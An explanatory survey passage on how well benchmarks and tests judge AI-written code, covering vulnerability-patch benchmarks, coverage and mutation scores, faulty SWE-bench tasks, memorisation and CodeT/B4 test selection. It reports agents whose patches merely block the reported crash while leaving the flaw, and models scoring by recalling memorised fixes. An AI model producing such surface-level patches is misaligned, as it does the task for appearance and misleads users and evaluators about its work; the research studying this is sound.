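*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in mruby, a compact version of the programming language Ruby. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into a single array, but in one situation it used the wrong threshold and left 15 arguments unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the compiled program then treated an ordinary value as the array's address and read memory it should not have accessed.

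The developer corrected the threshold in the compiler. An agent instead added a check, where the crash occurred, that the value was an array. The reported input no longer crashed the program, but a similar operation on a different kind of data still did. Worse, if the first of the 15 arguments was itself an array, it passed the check. The program then used that array's contents as the whole list of arguments and silently gave a wrong answer.

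Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents on 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects to see how often this happens. The best three stopped the original crash in over 97% of tasks. Their scores fell to 75–82% when the patches also had to withstand other crashing inputs for the same flaw, and to about half when the patched program also had to pass the project's tests and behave properly on harmless inputs.

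On harmless inputs, the agent's patch had to produce the same results as a reference patch that the researchers had checked by hand. Shen and colleagues also chose tasks in which the proper fix lies outside the functions that were running when the program crashed, so patches that merely block the crash are probably more common among these tasks than among security flaws in general.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, used the maintainers' own tests as the standard instead. They collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects, choosing only those where the developers had added or changed a test when fixing the bug. The agents did not see these tests.

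| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the developers' new tests | Share of crash-stopping patches that failed those tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

Few of these patches failed the projects' older tests, and about 95% of Opus 4.7's patches passed them. A third of the best model's crash-stopping patches fail the tests that came with the real fix, although the task looks nearly solved for the three models if the only check is whether the crash stops.

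A patch can fail those tests even though it fixes the security flaw. PHP's `range` function, which produces a sequence of values, used to crash when a program passed it the number 9.9 and an empty array. One possible patch raises an error unless both values are text. This stops the crash, but it also rejects the number 9.9 with the text "0", a combination that PHP is meant to accept. The developers' test checks this combination, so the patch fails.

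*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) reports similar failures in patches for six serious flaws disclosed in spring 2026. A patch had to close every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing anything else. But the grades are weaker evidence than the maintainers' tests because they came mainly from ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the two models that had written the patches. Each model graded its own patches and the other's.

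### Can an evaluator tell that a suite is weak?

Nearly all these studies relied on a developer's fix or a reference solution to find the mistakes. An evaluator who has neither can still gauge how thorough the tests are by measuring *code coverage*, the share of the code that they run. *Statement coverage* counts statements, and *branch coverage* counts the possible outcomes of each decision, such as true and false for an `if`. The original two tests run every statement in candidate A but never reach the case in which it returns `None`, so they cover one of its two branches.

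Coverage depends only on which code runs, so a test with no assertions can achieve 100%. *Mutation score* also depends on the assertions. The evaluator makes many copies of the program, plants one small fault in each, and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of planted faults that make at least one test fail, excluding changes that don't affect the program's behaviour. (Mutation here alters the program, whereas EvalPlus alters the inputs.) The table shows four faults that an evaluator might plant in candidate A.

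| Change to candidate A | Original two tests | With 5, 5, 3 → 3 added |
|---|---|---|
| `values[-2]` becomes `values[-1]` | caught | caught |
| `set(xs)` becomes `xs` | missed | caught |
| `> 1` becomes `> 2` | missed | caught |
| `> 1` becomes `>= 1` | missed | missed |

The mutation score rises from 1/4 to 3/4, and the evaluator learns that the original tests were weak. The last fault makes A raise an error on lists such as `[5, 5]` instead of returning `None`. Only a test that checks for `None`, and so rejects candidate D, could catch this fault. A perfect mutation score would therefore require a test stricter than the specification.

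Neither measure helps with candidate B. It has one statement and no branches, so a single test gives full coverage. An evaluator could plant three faults in it by changing `[-2]` to `[-1]`, changing `[-2]` to `[-3]`, or removing `sorted`. The original two tests catch all three, for a mutation score of 100%. But B's mistake is that it lacks a step for removing repeats, and neither measure can reveal a missing step because both assess the tests only against the code that is there. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the program is right, though a low score is a useful warning about the test suite.

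*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) measured how well coverage and mutation score guide the testing of model-written code. Five models wrote Python programs for tasks from four benchmarks. The researchers counted a program as faulty if its output differed from the reference solution's on at least one test input. They discarded any fault that at least a quarter of the tests revealed, then kept the remaining fault that was hardest to detect for each model and task, which left 6,066 faults.

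They then had a language model write a large pool of tests for these programs. They drew tests from the pool at random, kept each one only if it raised the chosen measure, and stopped when the selected tests scored as high as the whole pool. A test *triggers* a fault if it runs an input for which the faulty program and the reference solution give different outputs, and *detects* the fault if it also fails because of the wrong output. On average, the selected tests triggered 32.9% of the faults when chosen for statement coverage, 38.9% for branch coverage and 32.2% for mutation score. The tests detected only 1–2% of the faults.

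Most of the triggered faults therefore escaped because the assertions were wrong or too weak. Choosing tests to raise coverage or mutation score did little better than choosing the same number at random. The low detection rates do not apply to model-written code in general, because the researchers had removed the easy faults. Some of the "faults" may be defensible. Half the programs came from task descriptions deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and a program can differ from the reference solution by following a reasonable reading of such a description.

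Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) reached a more favourable result in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, but for code written by people. They had 11 models write more than 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. A set of tests counted as detecting a bug if at least one test failed on the buggy version and passed on the corrected one.

When the models saw the corrected version while writing the tests, models whose tests had higher branch coverage also tended to detect more bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. The correlation between mutation score and bug detection was the same. Both correlations are based on only 13 data points, one for each model or mode of a model. Among test suites from any single model, the correlations were weak, so these measures are better for choosing a model to write tests than for judging a particular suite.

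The favourable result disappeared when Zhao and colleagues gave the models the buggy version, which is closer to testing new code that may be wrong. Coverage then correlated only weakly with detecting the bug, even when they compared different models. They did not calculate mutation scores in this case because the standard procedure first discards every test that fails on the original program. If that program is wrong, the discarded tests include the ones that found the bug.

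## Correct code that fails the tests

Suppose the evaluator adds a test that expects `None` for the list `[5]`. Candidate A passes. Candidate D raises an error and fails, which is a false rejection because the specification leaves this case open. Candidate B also fails, because it crashes when it looks for the second-to-last item in a one-item list.

The log records a failed test for both B and D, with no sign that only B is wrong. This makes false rejections harder to prove than false acceptances. One extra input can expose a wrong program that passed, but when a program fails, somebody has to check the specification to decide whether the program or the test is wrong.

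In SWE-bench and similar benchmarks, the tests come from the developer's change, so they may check details that other correct fixes don't share. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 correct patches in which 45 differed from the developer's code, and some of those changed a different part of the program.

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI tried to remove tasks whose tests reject correct code when it selected the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Three developers reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. According to *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the reviewers flagged 61.1% of them for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for unclear descriptions.

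OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faulty tests remained after this review. The company ran its model o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The tests required particular implementation details in 35.5% of the tasks, checked features that the description did not mention in 18.8%, and had miscellaneous faults in 5.1%.

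One task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of the classes in a project. A user reported that pyreverse ignored *type hints*, which state what type of data a variable holds. For a variable `a` with the hint `str`, the user wanted the diagram to show `a : String`.

The developer's fix included a new helper function, `get_annotation`, which the test file imports. The name does not appear in the issue, so an agent might reasonably put the same logic in an existing function or give its own helper a different name. Python then raises an `ImportError` while loading the test file, so none of its tests run and the fix counts as a failure even if it draws exactly the diagram the user asked for. SWE-bench was filtered to remove tasks with missing names, but this one got through.

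A task from the algebra library SymPy has tests that cover more than the task describes. The function `nthroot_mod` finds the numbers whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. The task describes only one bug, where the function misses the root 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. The developer's pull request fixed this bug and two others, and its tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

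The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI chose because a model often failed them. Tests that reject correct code can cause such failures, so the figure can't be applied to all 500 tasks. The audit does give a minimum for the whole benchmark, since 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. Some of the other 362 tasks may also have overly strict tests that o3 passed because its solutions happened to match the developer's.

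### Faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Each task comes with written requirements and a description of any new functions, so agents should have less to guess. The best models' pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

In July 2026, five months after recommending the benchmark, OpenAI published an audit of it. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each flagged task with access to the project's code, and a researcher made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. Both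 figures may be too low because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories. Three can make correct code fail: tests that are too strict about details the instructions leave open, instructions that omit requirements the tests enforce, and instructions that mislead models about what the tests require. The fourth category, low-coverage tests, lets incomplete solutions pass. It was the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the agent-assisted review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. OpenAI's summary figure of about 30% broken tasks therefore includes both faults that lower scores and faults that raise them.

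OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) objects that the company published its findings from the two audits but not its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, other researchers cannot recalculate scores using only the sound tasks.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI and Reflection AI later revised the benchmark, repairing 391 of its 731 tasks and discarding 89. The main fault was an unstated requirement in 141 of these tasks and a defect in the grading setup or environment in 247. Some grading defects could make any solution fail. For example, the software that ran the tests sometimes started as many as 128 processes for a small test file and then crashed with the message "no tests ran".

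A task from vuls, a security scanner, had an unstated requirement. The instructions told the agent to fall back on an application's folder name, so two agents' programs reported "Sample.app". The test expected "Sample" because the developer's fix removed the ".app" ending. The team repaired the task by adding this requirement to the instructions.

An engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the developer's fix then wrote a solution from each set of edited instructions. Dan and colleagues kept an edit only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This directly checks for false rejection, although one passing solution doesn't guarantee that the tests would accept every correct solution.

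On the 642 tasks in the new version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%. The researchers had used its failed attempts to help find faulty tasks, which may have favoured it. But Kimi K3, which was not used in that search, scored 97.5%, so very few of the remaining tasks are beyond current models.

Adding detail to the instructions can also give away the solution, a problem that *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) examines. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, from the automation software Ansible, the tests import the function `get_best_parsable_locale`. A short hint gives the function's name, file and arguments. The full hint is 13 times as long and also names the command to run, the language settings to prefer and the error to raise.

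The study's short hints list only new names that are defined in the developer's code and used in the tests, or the reverse. On 131 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, this rule gave an average of 1.2 names per task, compared with 17.2 under a rule modelled on the benchmark's own hints. GPT 5.6 Luna solved 69.5% of the tasks with the shortest list and 70.2% to 72.5% with longer ones, so the extra names made little difference. A list of names would have prevented the false rejection in the pylint task but would not have helped in the vuls task, where the missing detail was a value.

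### Detecting and loosening strict tests

Having experts review every task is expensive, so Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for tests that are too strict. Each model received a task's description and tests, but not the original fix. Aggarwal and Hu asked each model to imagine competent developers who had seen neither the tests nor the original fix, and to judge whether every correct fix those developers might write would pass. If both models answered no, they flagged the task.

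Aggarwal and Hu checked this method on 206 tasks that had already been classified as either sound or too strict, based on earlier evidence. The two models flagged 89% of the overly strict tasks and 4% of the sound ones. These were clear cases, so the method may be less accurate on borderline tasks.

Across the full benchmarks, the models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. One flagged issue describes a Django date form that crashes when it receives a very large year, month or day. The test requires the exact text "0-0-0", which the issue never mentions. A fix that returned the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

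The 30 highest-scoring agents on SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The flagged tasks might have been harder, so Aggarwal and Hu asked Opus 5.5 to loosen their tests without showing it any agent's patch. The loosened tests still had to fail on the unfixed code and accept both the developer's fix and the agents' patches that had already passed. They then re-graded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, and 61% passed.

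Some of those newly accepted patches are probably wrong, because a loosened test can also accept faulty code. If the evaluator changed the test for `[5]` to accept either `None` or an error, D would pass, but so would B, because its crash also counts as an error.

To estimate the size of this effect, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen tests in 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of the patches that had failed the original tests, 29% passed the loosened ones, and most of these were in five tasks. The researchers inspected a few from each of the five. In four tasks, the inspected patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had covered.

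If every newly accepted patch on the flagged tasks were correct, each of the 30 agents would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, with a median of 45. The agents originally solved an average of about 373 of the 500 tasks. If the patches originally accepted for those tasks were all correct too, the false rejection rate β from this source would be about 45/(373 + 45), or 11%. This figure is rough because some patches in both groups are wrong.

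The extra credit would change the rank of 28 of the 30 agents. But *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong et al., 2026) found no statistically significant difference between any two of the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified. When scores are this close, a few tasks can reorder the leaderboard without showing that one agent is better than another.

### Models that remember the fix

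An agent can sometimes pass an unfair test by guessing the missing detail or working it out from the surrounding code. The model may also have memorized the detail. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, so a model's training data may include the developer's fix, a problem known as *contamination*.

OpenAI saw signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter with this name in about version 4.1 or 4.2 (it was 4.1), and included a decision to implement it.

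OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per task to test what they had memorized. GPT-5 had access to the developer's fix and could have revealed it, so another model checked the strongest examples for leaks. All three models reproduced the fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced Django's new rule for valid usernames when given only the task's identifier.

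A model that remembers details the tests require but the task doesn't state can score higher without writing better code. Suppose two models write correct fixes for the same 80 of 100 tasks, but the tests for 20 of those 80 require an unstated name. If the first model never finds the right name and the second remembers half of them, they score 60 and 70. The false rejection rate is 25% for the first model and 12.5% for the second, so the faulty tests distort the comparison.

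Passing a strict test does not prove contamination, because the required detail may be what most programmers would choose anyway. Aggarwal and Hu found four supposedly sound tasks in their validation set where the tests accepted only one of several choices, such as a particular order for a list. Nearly all the top agents passed them.

Contamination affects other benchmarks too. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of HumanEval and MBPP. It found gaps of 32% to 62.5% between models' performance on the problems most similar to their training data and on those least similar. Familiar problems may also be easier, so memory need not explain the whole gap. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI's tests found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Two months later, however, OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-5.5 noted evidence of memorisation on that benchmark. (An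 agent with internet access can also look up a published fix during a test, which requires no memory.)

### Strengthening tests without rejecting correct code

Tests added to catch wrong programs may also reject correct ones. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *SWE-ABS* when they strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Their system gives a language model the issue, the developer's fix and the original tests, and asks it to write more tests. Because the model sees the fix, it may copy incidental details into the tests, such as the wording of an error message. The system therefore asks the model to find such tests and make them more general. It then adds tests for any relevant lines of code that the existing tests don't run.

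Next, the model writes patches that look plausible but contain subtle mistakes. Three models vote on whether each patch is equivalent to the developer's fix. If a non-equivalent patch passes the tests, the system adds a test to reject it. If an equivalent patch fails, the system loosens the test it failed.

The top 30 agents produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of these patches (19.8%). The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

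In one task, Django had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, and 25 patches passed without converting it to text. They failed a new test in which the password was a number. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong, but whether they are wrong depends on whether the issue implies that a password might be stored as a number.

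The researchers inspected the new tests by hand and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks were still tied to the developer's fix. They corrected these tests before arriving at the figure of 2,184 rejected patches. Leaving out the 53 tasks lowers that figure to 1,683. About a tenth of the tasks therefore account for 23% of the rejections, and these are the most doubtful because the corrections may have missed something. The other 1,683 are still 15% of all the patches that had passed.

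Yu and colleagues call 10.6% (53 of 500) a false-negative rate, but it is the share of *tasks* with an unfair new test, whereas β is the share of correct *programs* that the tests reject. To measure β, they would have had to run the new tests on patches already known to be correct.

Carefully repairing the tests can reduce both kinds of error. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark covering less common programming languages, gives an example of each. In one task, the original tests required a conversion between two text formats that the task description had not requested. Three patches that had failed these tests passed after the repair. In another task, the original tests covered only some of the error types in the description, and the repaired tests rejected a patch that had wrongly passed.

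*TestJack* (2026), which presents a system for auditing coding benchmarks, does not count a new test against a program if the test checks an ambiguous requirement. It treats a requirement as ambiguous if the description does not state it and most models that passed the original tests ignore it. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark had an incomplete description.

If A, B and D came from three different models, the rule would exclude the test that expects `None` for `[5]`, because all three passed the original tests, only A returns `None`, and the specification doesn't require it. The test that expects 3 for `[5, 5, 3]` would still count, because the specification includes the word "distinct". The evaluator could then reject B without rejecting D.

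## Tests written by a language model

An evaluator who has a specification but no tests can ask a language model to write some. Each test consists of an input, such as the list `[5, 5, 3]`, and an expected output, such as 3. Only the expected output needs an oracle. Any list of integers is a usable input for the running example, and an unhelpful one wastes only a little computing time, but a wrong expected output does more harm. If the model overlooks the word "distinct" and writes that `[5, 5, 3]` should give 5, the test falsely accepts candidate B and falsely rejects A and D.

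Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined both parts in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B, each wrote tests for 895 complex Java functions with four prompting methods, producing 14,320 test files. Of these, 3,991 were unusable, mostly because they did not compile or stopped with an error. In 623 of the unusable files (15.6%, or about 4% of all files), the problem was a wrong expected output.

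The 4% is weak evidence of how well models work out answers from a specification. The models could see each function's source code, and Shi and colleagues counted an expected output as wrong if it differed from what the function returned. A model could therefore find the answer by tracing the code. If a function had a bug, a test that expected the buggy output would have counted as right.

The tests included some kinds of input much more often than others. Among the files that ran, they included an empty input in only 38.8% of the cases where one was possible, a null value (Java's counterpart to `None`) in 34.8% and a negative number in 23.8%, but true-or-false inputs in more than 93%. For the running example, a model with the same tendencies would write many lists like `[4, 9, 7]` and few empty ones.

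### Agreement between programs and tests

An evaluator who doesn't know which programs and tests are wrong can look for programs and tests that agree with each other. The best-known method for this is *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). A model writes many programs for a task and, separately, many tests. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. It scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass, then returns any program from the highest-scoring group.

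Suppose the model writes three correct tests for the running example: `[1, 2, 3]` gives 2, `[4, 9, 7]` gives 7 and `[5, 5, 3]` gives 3. Candidates A and D pass all three, so their group scores 2 × 3 = 6. B passes two tests and scores 1 × 2 = 2, and C scores 0, so CodeT returns A or D.

The method assumes that the programs and tests are independent random samples from the model, and that wrong programs rarely agree by chance. When both assumptions hold, a large group of programs that passes many tests is probably right.

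On HumanEval, choosing a program this way with up to 500 generated tests per task raised the success rate of the Codex model code-davinci-002 from 47.0% to 65.8%. Even ten tests per task raised it to 56.5%. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the rate rose only from 0.7% to 2.1%. The quality of the tests mattered too. InCoder, a weaker model, scored 34.4% on the MBPP benchmark with its own tests and 50.3% with tests from code-davinci-002.

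One HumanEval task shows why the score depends on the number of programs as well as the number of tests. The function must check that every number in a list is below a threshold. Thirty programs wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold and passed 226 generated tests, while the 61 correct programs passed 218. Ranking by tests alone would have selected a wrong program, but multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests gives 13,298 for the correct group and 6,780 for the other.

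The same multiplication can favour a shared mistake. Suppose a model writes ten programs for the running example, four that work like A and six that omit the "distinct" condition and work like B. The model also writes six tests, one of which is based on the same misreading.

| Generated test | Four programs like A | Six programs like B |
|---|---|---|
| `[1, 2, 3]` → 2 | pass | pass |
| `[4, 9, 7]` → 7 | pass | pass |
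| `[8, 6, 1]` → 6 | pass | pass |
| `[5, 5, 3]` → 3 | pass | fail |
| `[7, 7, 2]` → 2 | pass | fail |
| `[9, 9, 4]` → 9 (wrong) | fail | pass |
| Score | 4 × 5 = 20 | 6 × 4 = 24 |

CodeT returns a wrong program, even though five of the six tests are right and the correct programs pass more tests than the wrong ones do. If one of the six wrong programs had implemented the specification correctly, the correct group would have scored 25 and the wrong group 20.

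Chen, Zhang and colleagues report a case in which CodeT scored wrong programs above correct ones. A HumanEval task asks for a list in ascending or descending order, depending on whether "sum( first index value, last index value)" is odd or even. The intended meaning is the first value plus the last. Four programs added up the whole list instead and passed 138 tests, for a score of 552. Three correct programs passed 158 tests and scored 474. On 53 of the 164 tasks, an early Codex model wrote a correct program but CodeT did not rank that program's group first. The researchers attributed about 80% of these cases to the model's failure to understand the task.

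Researchers still use the method. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) includes CodeT as a baseline, and *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) uses the same kind of agreement to filter out bad tests rather than bad programs. In the example above, keeping only the tests that the winning group passes would retain the wrong test and discard the two that expose the misreading.

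### What the best possible choice would require

CodeT's score is a rule of thumb. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B4*, asked what the best rule would be. Let *E* be the table of passes and failures, *x* a guess about which programs are right and *y* a guess about which tests are right. The best rule, on their definition, picks the pair of guesses that is most probable given the table. By Bayes' theorem,

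P(*x*, *y* | *E*) ∝ P(*E* | *x*, *y*) · P(*x*, *y*)

The first factor on the right is the probability of seeing this table if the guesses are true, and the second is how plausible the guesses were beforehand. To work these out, Chen, Hong and colleagues make three assumptions:

- At least one program is right, and all right programs pass exactly the same tests, which are the right tests.
- Whether each program or test is right is an independent random event.
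- Whether a program passes a test depends only on whether that program and that test are right.

The probability then depends on four unknown rates: how often a program is right, how often a test is right, how often a wrong program passes a right test, and how often a wrong program passes a wrong test. The third is like the false acceptance rate α, but for a single test instead of a whole suite. Computing the probability exactly requires averaging over all possible values of these rates, weighted by how likely each value is. The best rule exists, but nobody can compute it because those weights are unknown.

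B4 fills the gap with assumed weights, chosen so that each average becomes a Beta function, which standard software can calculate. For a group of *g* programs that pass *t* tests, out of *N* programs and *M* tests, the score is

```
Beta(n1 + 1, m1 − n1 + 1) · Beta(n0 + 1, m0 − n0 + u)
  · Beta(g + v, N − g + 1) · Beta(t + v, M − t + 1)
```

The score assumes that the group's programs and the tests they pass are correct, and that all other programs and tests are wrong. The other programs pass *n1* of their *m1* runs on correct tests and *n0* of their *m0* runs on wrong tests. A larger *u* represents a stronger belief that wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests, since a program would have to make the same mistake as the test. A larger *v* favours large groups that pass many tests, much as CodeT does.

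Chen, Hong and colleagues proved that the error in the estimated probability is limited by how far the assumed weights are from the true ones. If the weights are right, B4 gives the same probabilities as the ideal rule. For the ten programs and six tests above, the choice of weights changes which group scores higher. With *u* = 10,000 and *v* = 1,000, the misreading scores about three times as high as the correct group, but with *u* = 100,000, the correct group scores about 31 times as high as the misreading. The researchers tested both settings.

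The table of passes and failures is the same whichever group is right. If the correct group is right, six wrong programs each passed one wrong test, for six unlikely passes. If the misreading is right, four wrong programs each passed two wrong tests, for eight. A larger *u* penalises each unlikely pass more heavily, and the correct group ranks higher because it implies fewer of them.

They also proved when simpler rules work. Choosing the program that passes the most tests becomes reliable as the number of correct tests grows. But its accuracy falls towards zero as the number of wrong programs grows, because one of them will eventually pass enough tests by luck. With CodeT, generating more programs helps only if the share of programs in the correct group, multiplied by the number of tests that group passes, exceeds the same product for every wrong group. In the example, the product is 0.4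 × 5 = 2.0 for the correct group and 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for the wrong one, so generating thousands more programs in the same proportions would make the wrong choice almost certain.

On tasks where a model had written both right and wrong programs, B4's success rate was 6.1% to 7.5% higher than CodeT's in relative terms. The largest gain was from 16.0% to 24.0%, on competition problems where fewer than half of the programs were right.

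Two of B4's shortcuts could in principle lead to worse choices. It treats each group as entirely right or entirely wrong, and it looks for the most probable complete set of guesses, which need not contain the program most likely to be right. *When Exact Inference Changes Code Selection* (Cai, 2026) derives an exact formula for each program's probability of being right. With B4's default settings, the formula selected the same programs as B4 in all 2,421 comparisons on 807 saved tables, and again in 4,035 comparisons on tables from another source. More exact calculation is therefore unlikely to help, and any improvement has to come from better assumptions or tests.

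The assumption of independence is the hardest to defend. Chen, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that wrong programs with similar errors may pass and fail the same tests, and that wrong programs may pass wrong tests when a model misinterprets the task.

### Tests written after the code

The risk of a shared mistake grows if the model has seen the code it is supposed to test. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured this effect with five models: Llama 3.3 (70B), Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. Each model wrote ten programs for every task in three Python benchmarks. The researchers considered only programs that ran, gave a wrong output on at least one of the benchmark's tests and failed no more than half of them. For each task, they kept the program with the fewest failures, so the remaining faults were hard to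 find.

Each model then wrote tests under two conditions. In the first, it saw only the task description in a fresh conversation. In the second, the researchers inserted the faulty program into the conversation as if it were the model's own earlier answer to the task, then asked the model to test it. Tests written from the task description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code. All five models did worse after the code, by 8 to 18 percentage points.

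When Konstantinou and colleagues gave the model both the description and the code in a single request, detection was only 1.9 points higher than with the code alone, and 13.2 points lower than with the description alone. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to question and correct its own tests, did not close that gap. Tests written from the description alone also did better than tests written from both on MBPP tasks that other researchers had deliberately made vaguer.

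There were at least as many of the weaker tests, and they ran at least as much of the code. Tests written from the task alone often triggered fewer faults but detected more of them, which suggests that the difference came from the expected outputs. A model that has just written candidate B might well choose to test `[5, 5, 3]`, but follow B's logic and write 5 as the expected output. B would then pass the test even though the input triggers its fault.

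The two rates do not apply to faulty code in general, because the researchers had removed the obvious faults. Starting a fresh conversation also does not make the model's errors fully independent of its earlier ones, because task wording that misleads it once may mislead it again.

Repairing the tests can introduce mistakes. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026) found in *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* that nearly 20% of model-written tests for six Java projects did not compile and almost 43% failed when run. Their generator sends such errors back to the model to fix. If the program is wrong, however, a failing test may have exposed the fault, and repairing the test can replace a correct expected result with a wrong one. In the later study, the generator therefore repaired only tests that did not compile.

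### Generated tests on real projects

In a real project, running a generated test on the unfixed code can at least show whether it detects the reported bug. *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024) adapts SWE-bench to measure this. An agent receives an issue and writes tests. It succeeds if at least one test fails before the developer's fix and passes after it, and no test fails on the fixed code. The best agent, which used GPT-4, succeeded on 18.5% of 276 issues.

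The researchers also used generated tests to filter fixes. The agent wrote a fix and a set of tests for each issue, and they kept the fix only if it passed all the tests. Of the fixes they kept, 47.8% were correct according to the benchmark, more than twice the share without the filter. But the filter also rejected 80% of the correct fixes (its false rejection rate β).

The agent had correctly fixed 50 of the 276 issues before filtering. If it produced a fix for every issue, the filter kept roughly 10 correct fixes and 11 of the 226 wrong ones (about 5%). The filter could suit a developer who wants a few fixes worth reading, but it is no use for measuring how many fixes are correct.

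Wu and colleagues describe a later experiment on 449 tasks with stronger models and a specialised test generator. Among the patches that passed the generated tests, 50 of the 229 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of the 176 from GPT-4o failed the benchmark's hidden tests. These are shares of the accepted patches, so they are not values of α.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error more directly in *SWEPatchTest*. They collected 82,579 agent-written patches for 619 tasks and used the benchmark's official tests to label each one right or wrong. An average task has about 45 right patches and 89 wrong ones. Twelve agents then wrote tests for each task, and the researchers ran these tests on the old code, the reference patch and all the other patches.

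| Agent's model | Tests fail on the old code and pass on the reference | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches accepted | All of these correct on the same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |

GPT-5.6-sol's tests reproduced the reference's behaviour on 59.29% of the tasks, but they also classified all the other patches correctly on only 9.21%. The second criterion is strict. Tests that classified each patch correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others, would classify all 134 correctly on only 26% of tasks. As Wu and colleagues point out, the result also depends on how many patches the researchers collected.

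The rates for individual patches are more informative. GPT-5.6-sol's tests accepted about 11% of wrong patches and rejected about half of the right ones. If half of an agent's patches were right, filtering with these tests would leave a set that is about 81% right. Lu and colleagues had removed tasks that most agents found easy, so the tests would probably do better on an ordinary mix of tasks.

One task comes from Caddy, a web server. Its `default_bind` option should accept several network addresses, but the server would not start if the user listed more than one. GPT-5.6-sol's tests failed on the old code and passed on the reference patch, as they should. But they did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do, so they accepted a patch labelled incorrect. They also required an error when the option was empty, though neither the issue nor the official tests require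 one, so they rejected a patch labelled correct.

The issue does not mention the order of the addresses, so the patch with the "wrong" order may be a reasonable fix that the official tests are too strict to accept. All the labels in SWEPatchTest carry this uncertainty. Lu and colleagues reduced it by using a language model and manual review to exclude tasks whose official tests seemed too weak or too strict.

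### Checks that need no expected output

An evaluator can avoid some wrong expected outputs by asking the model for tests that don't need them. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-Based Test Generation* that a test can instead check a safety condition or a relation between the results of several runs.

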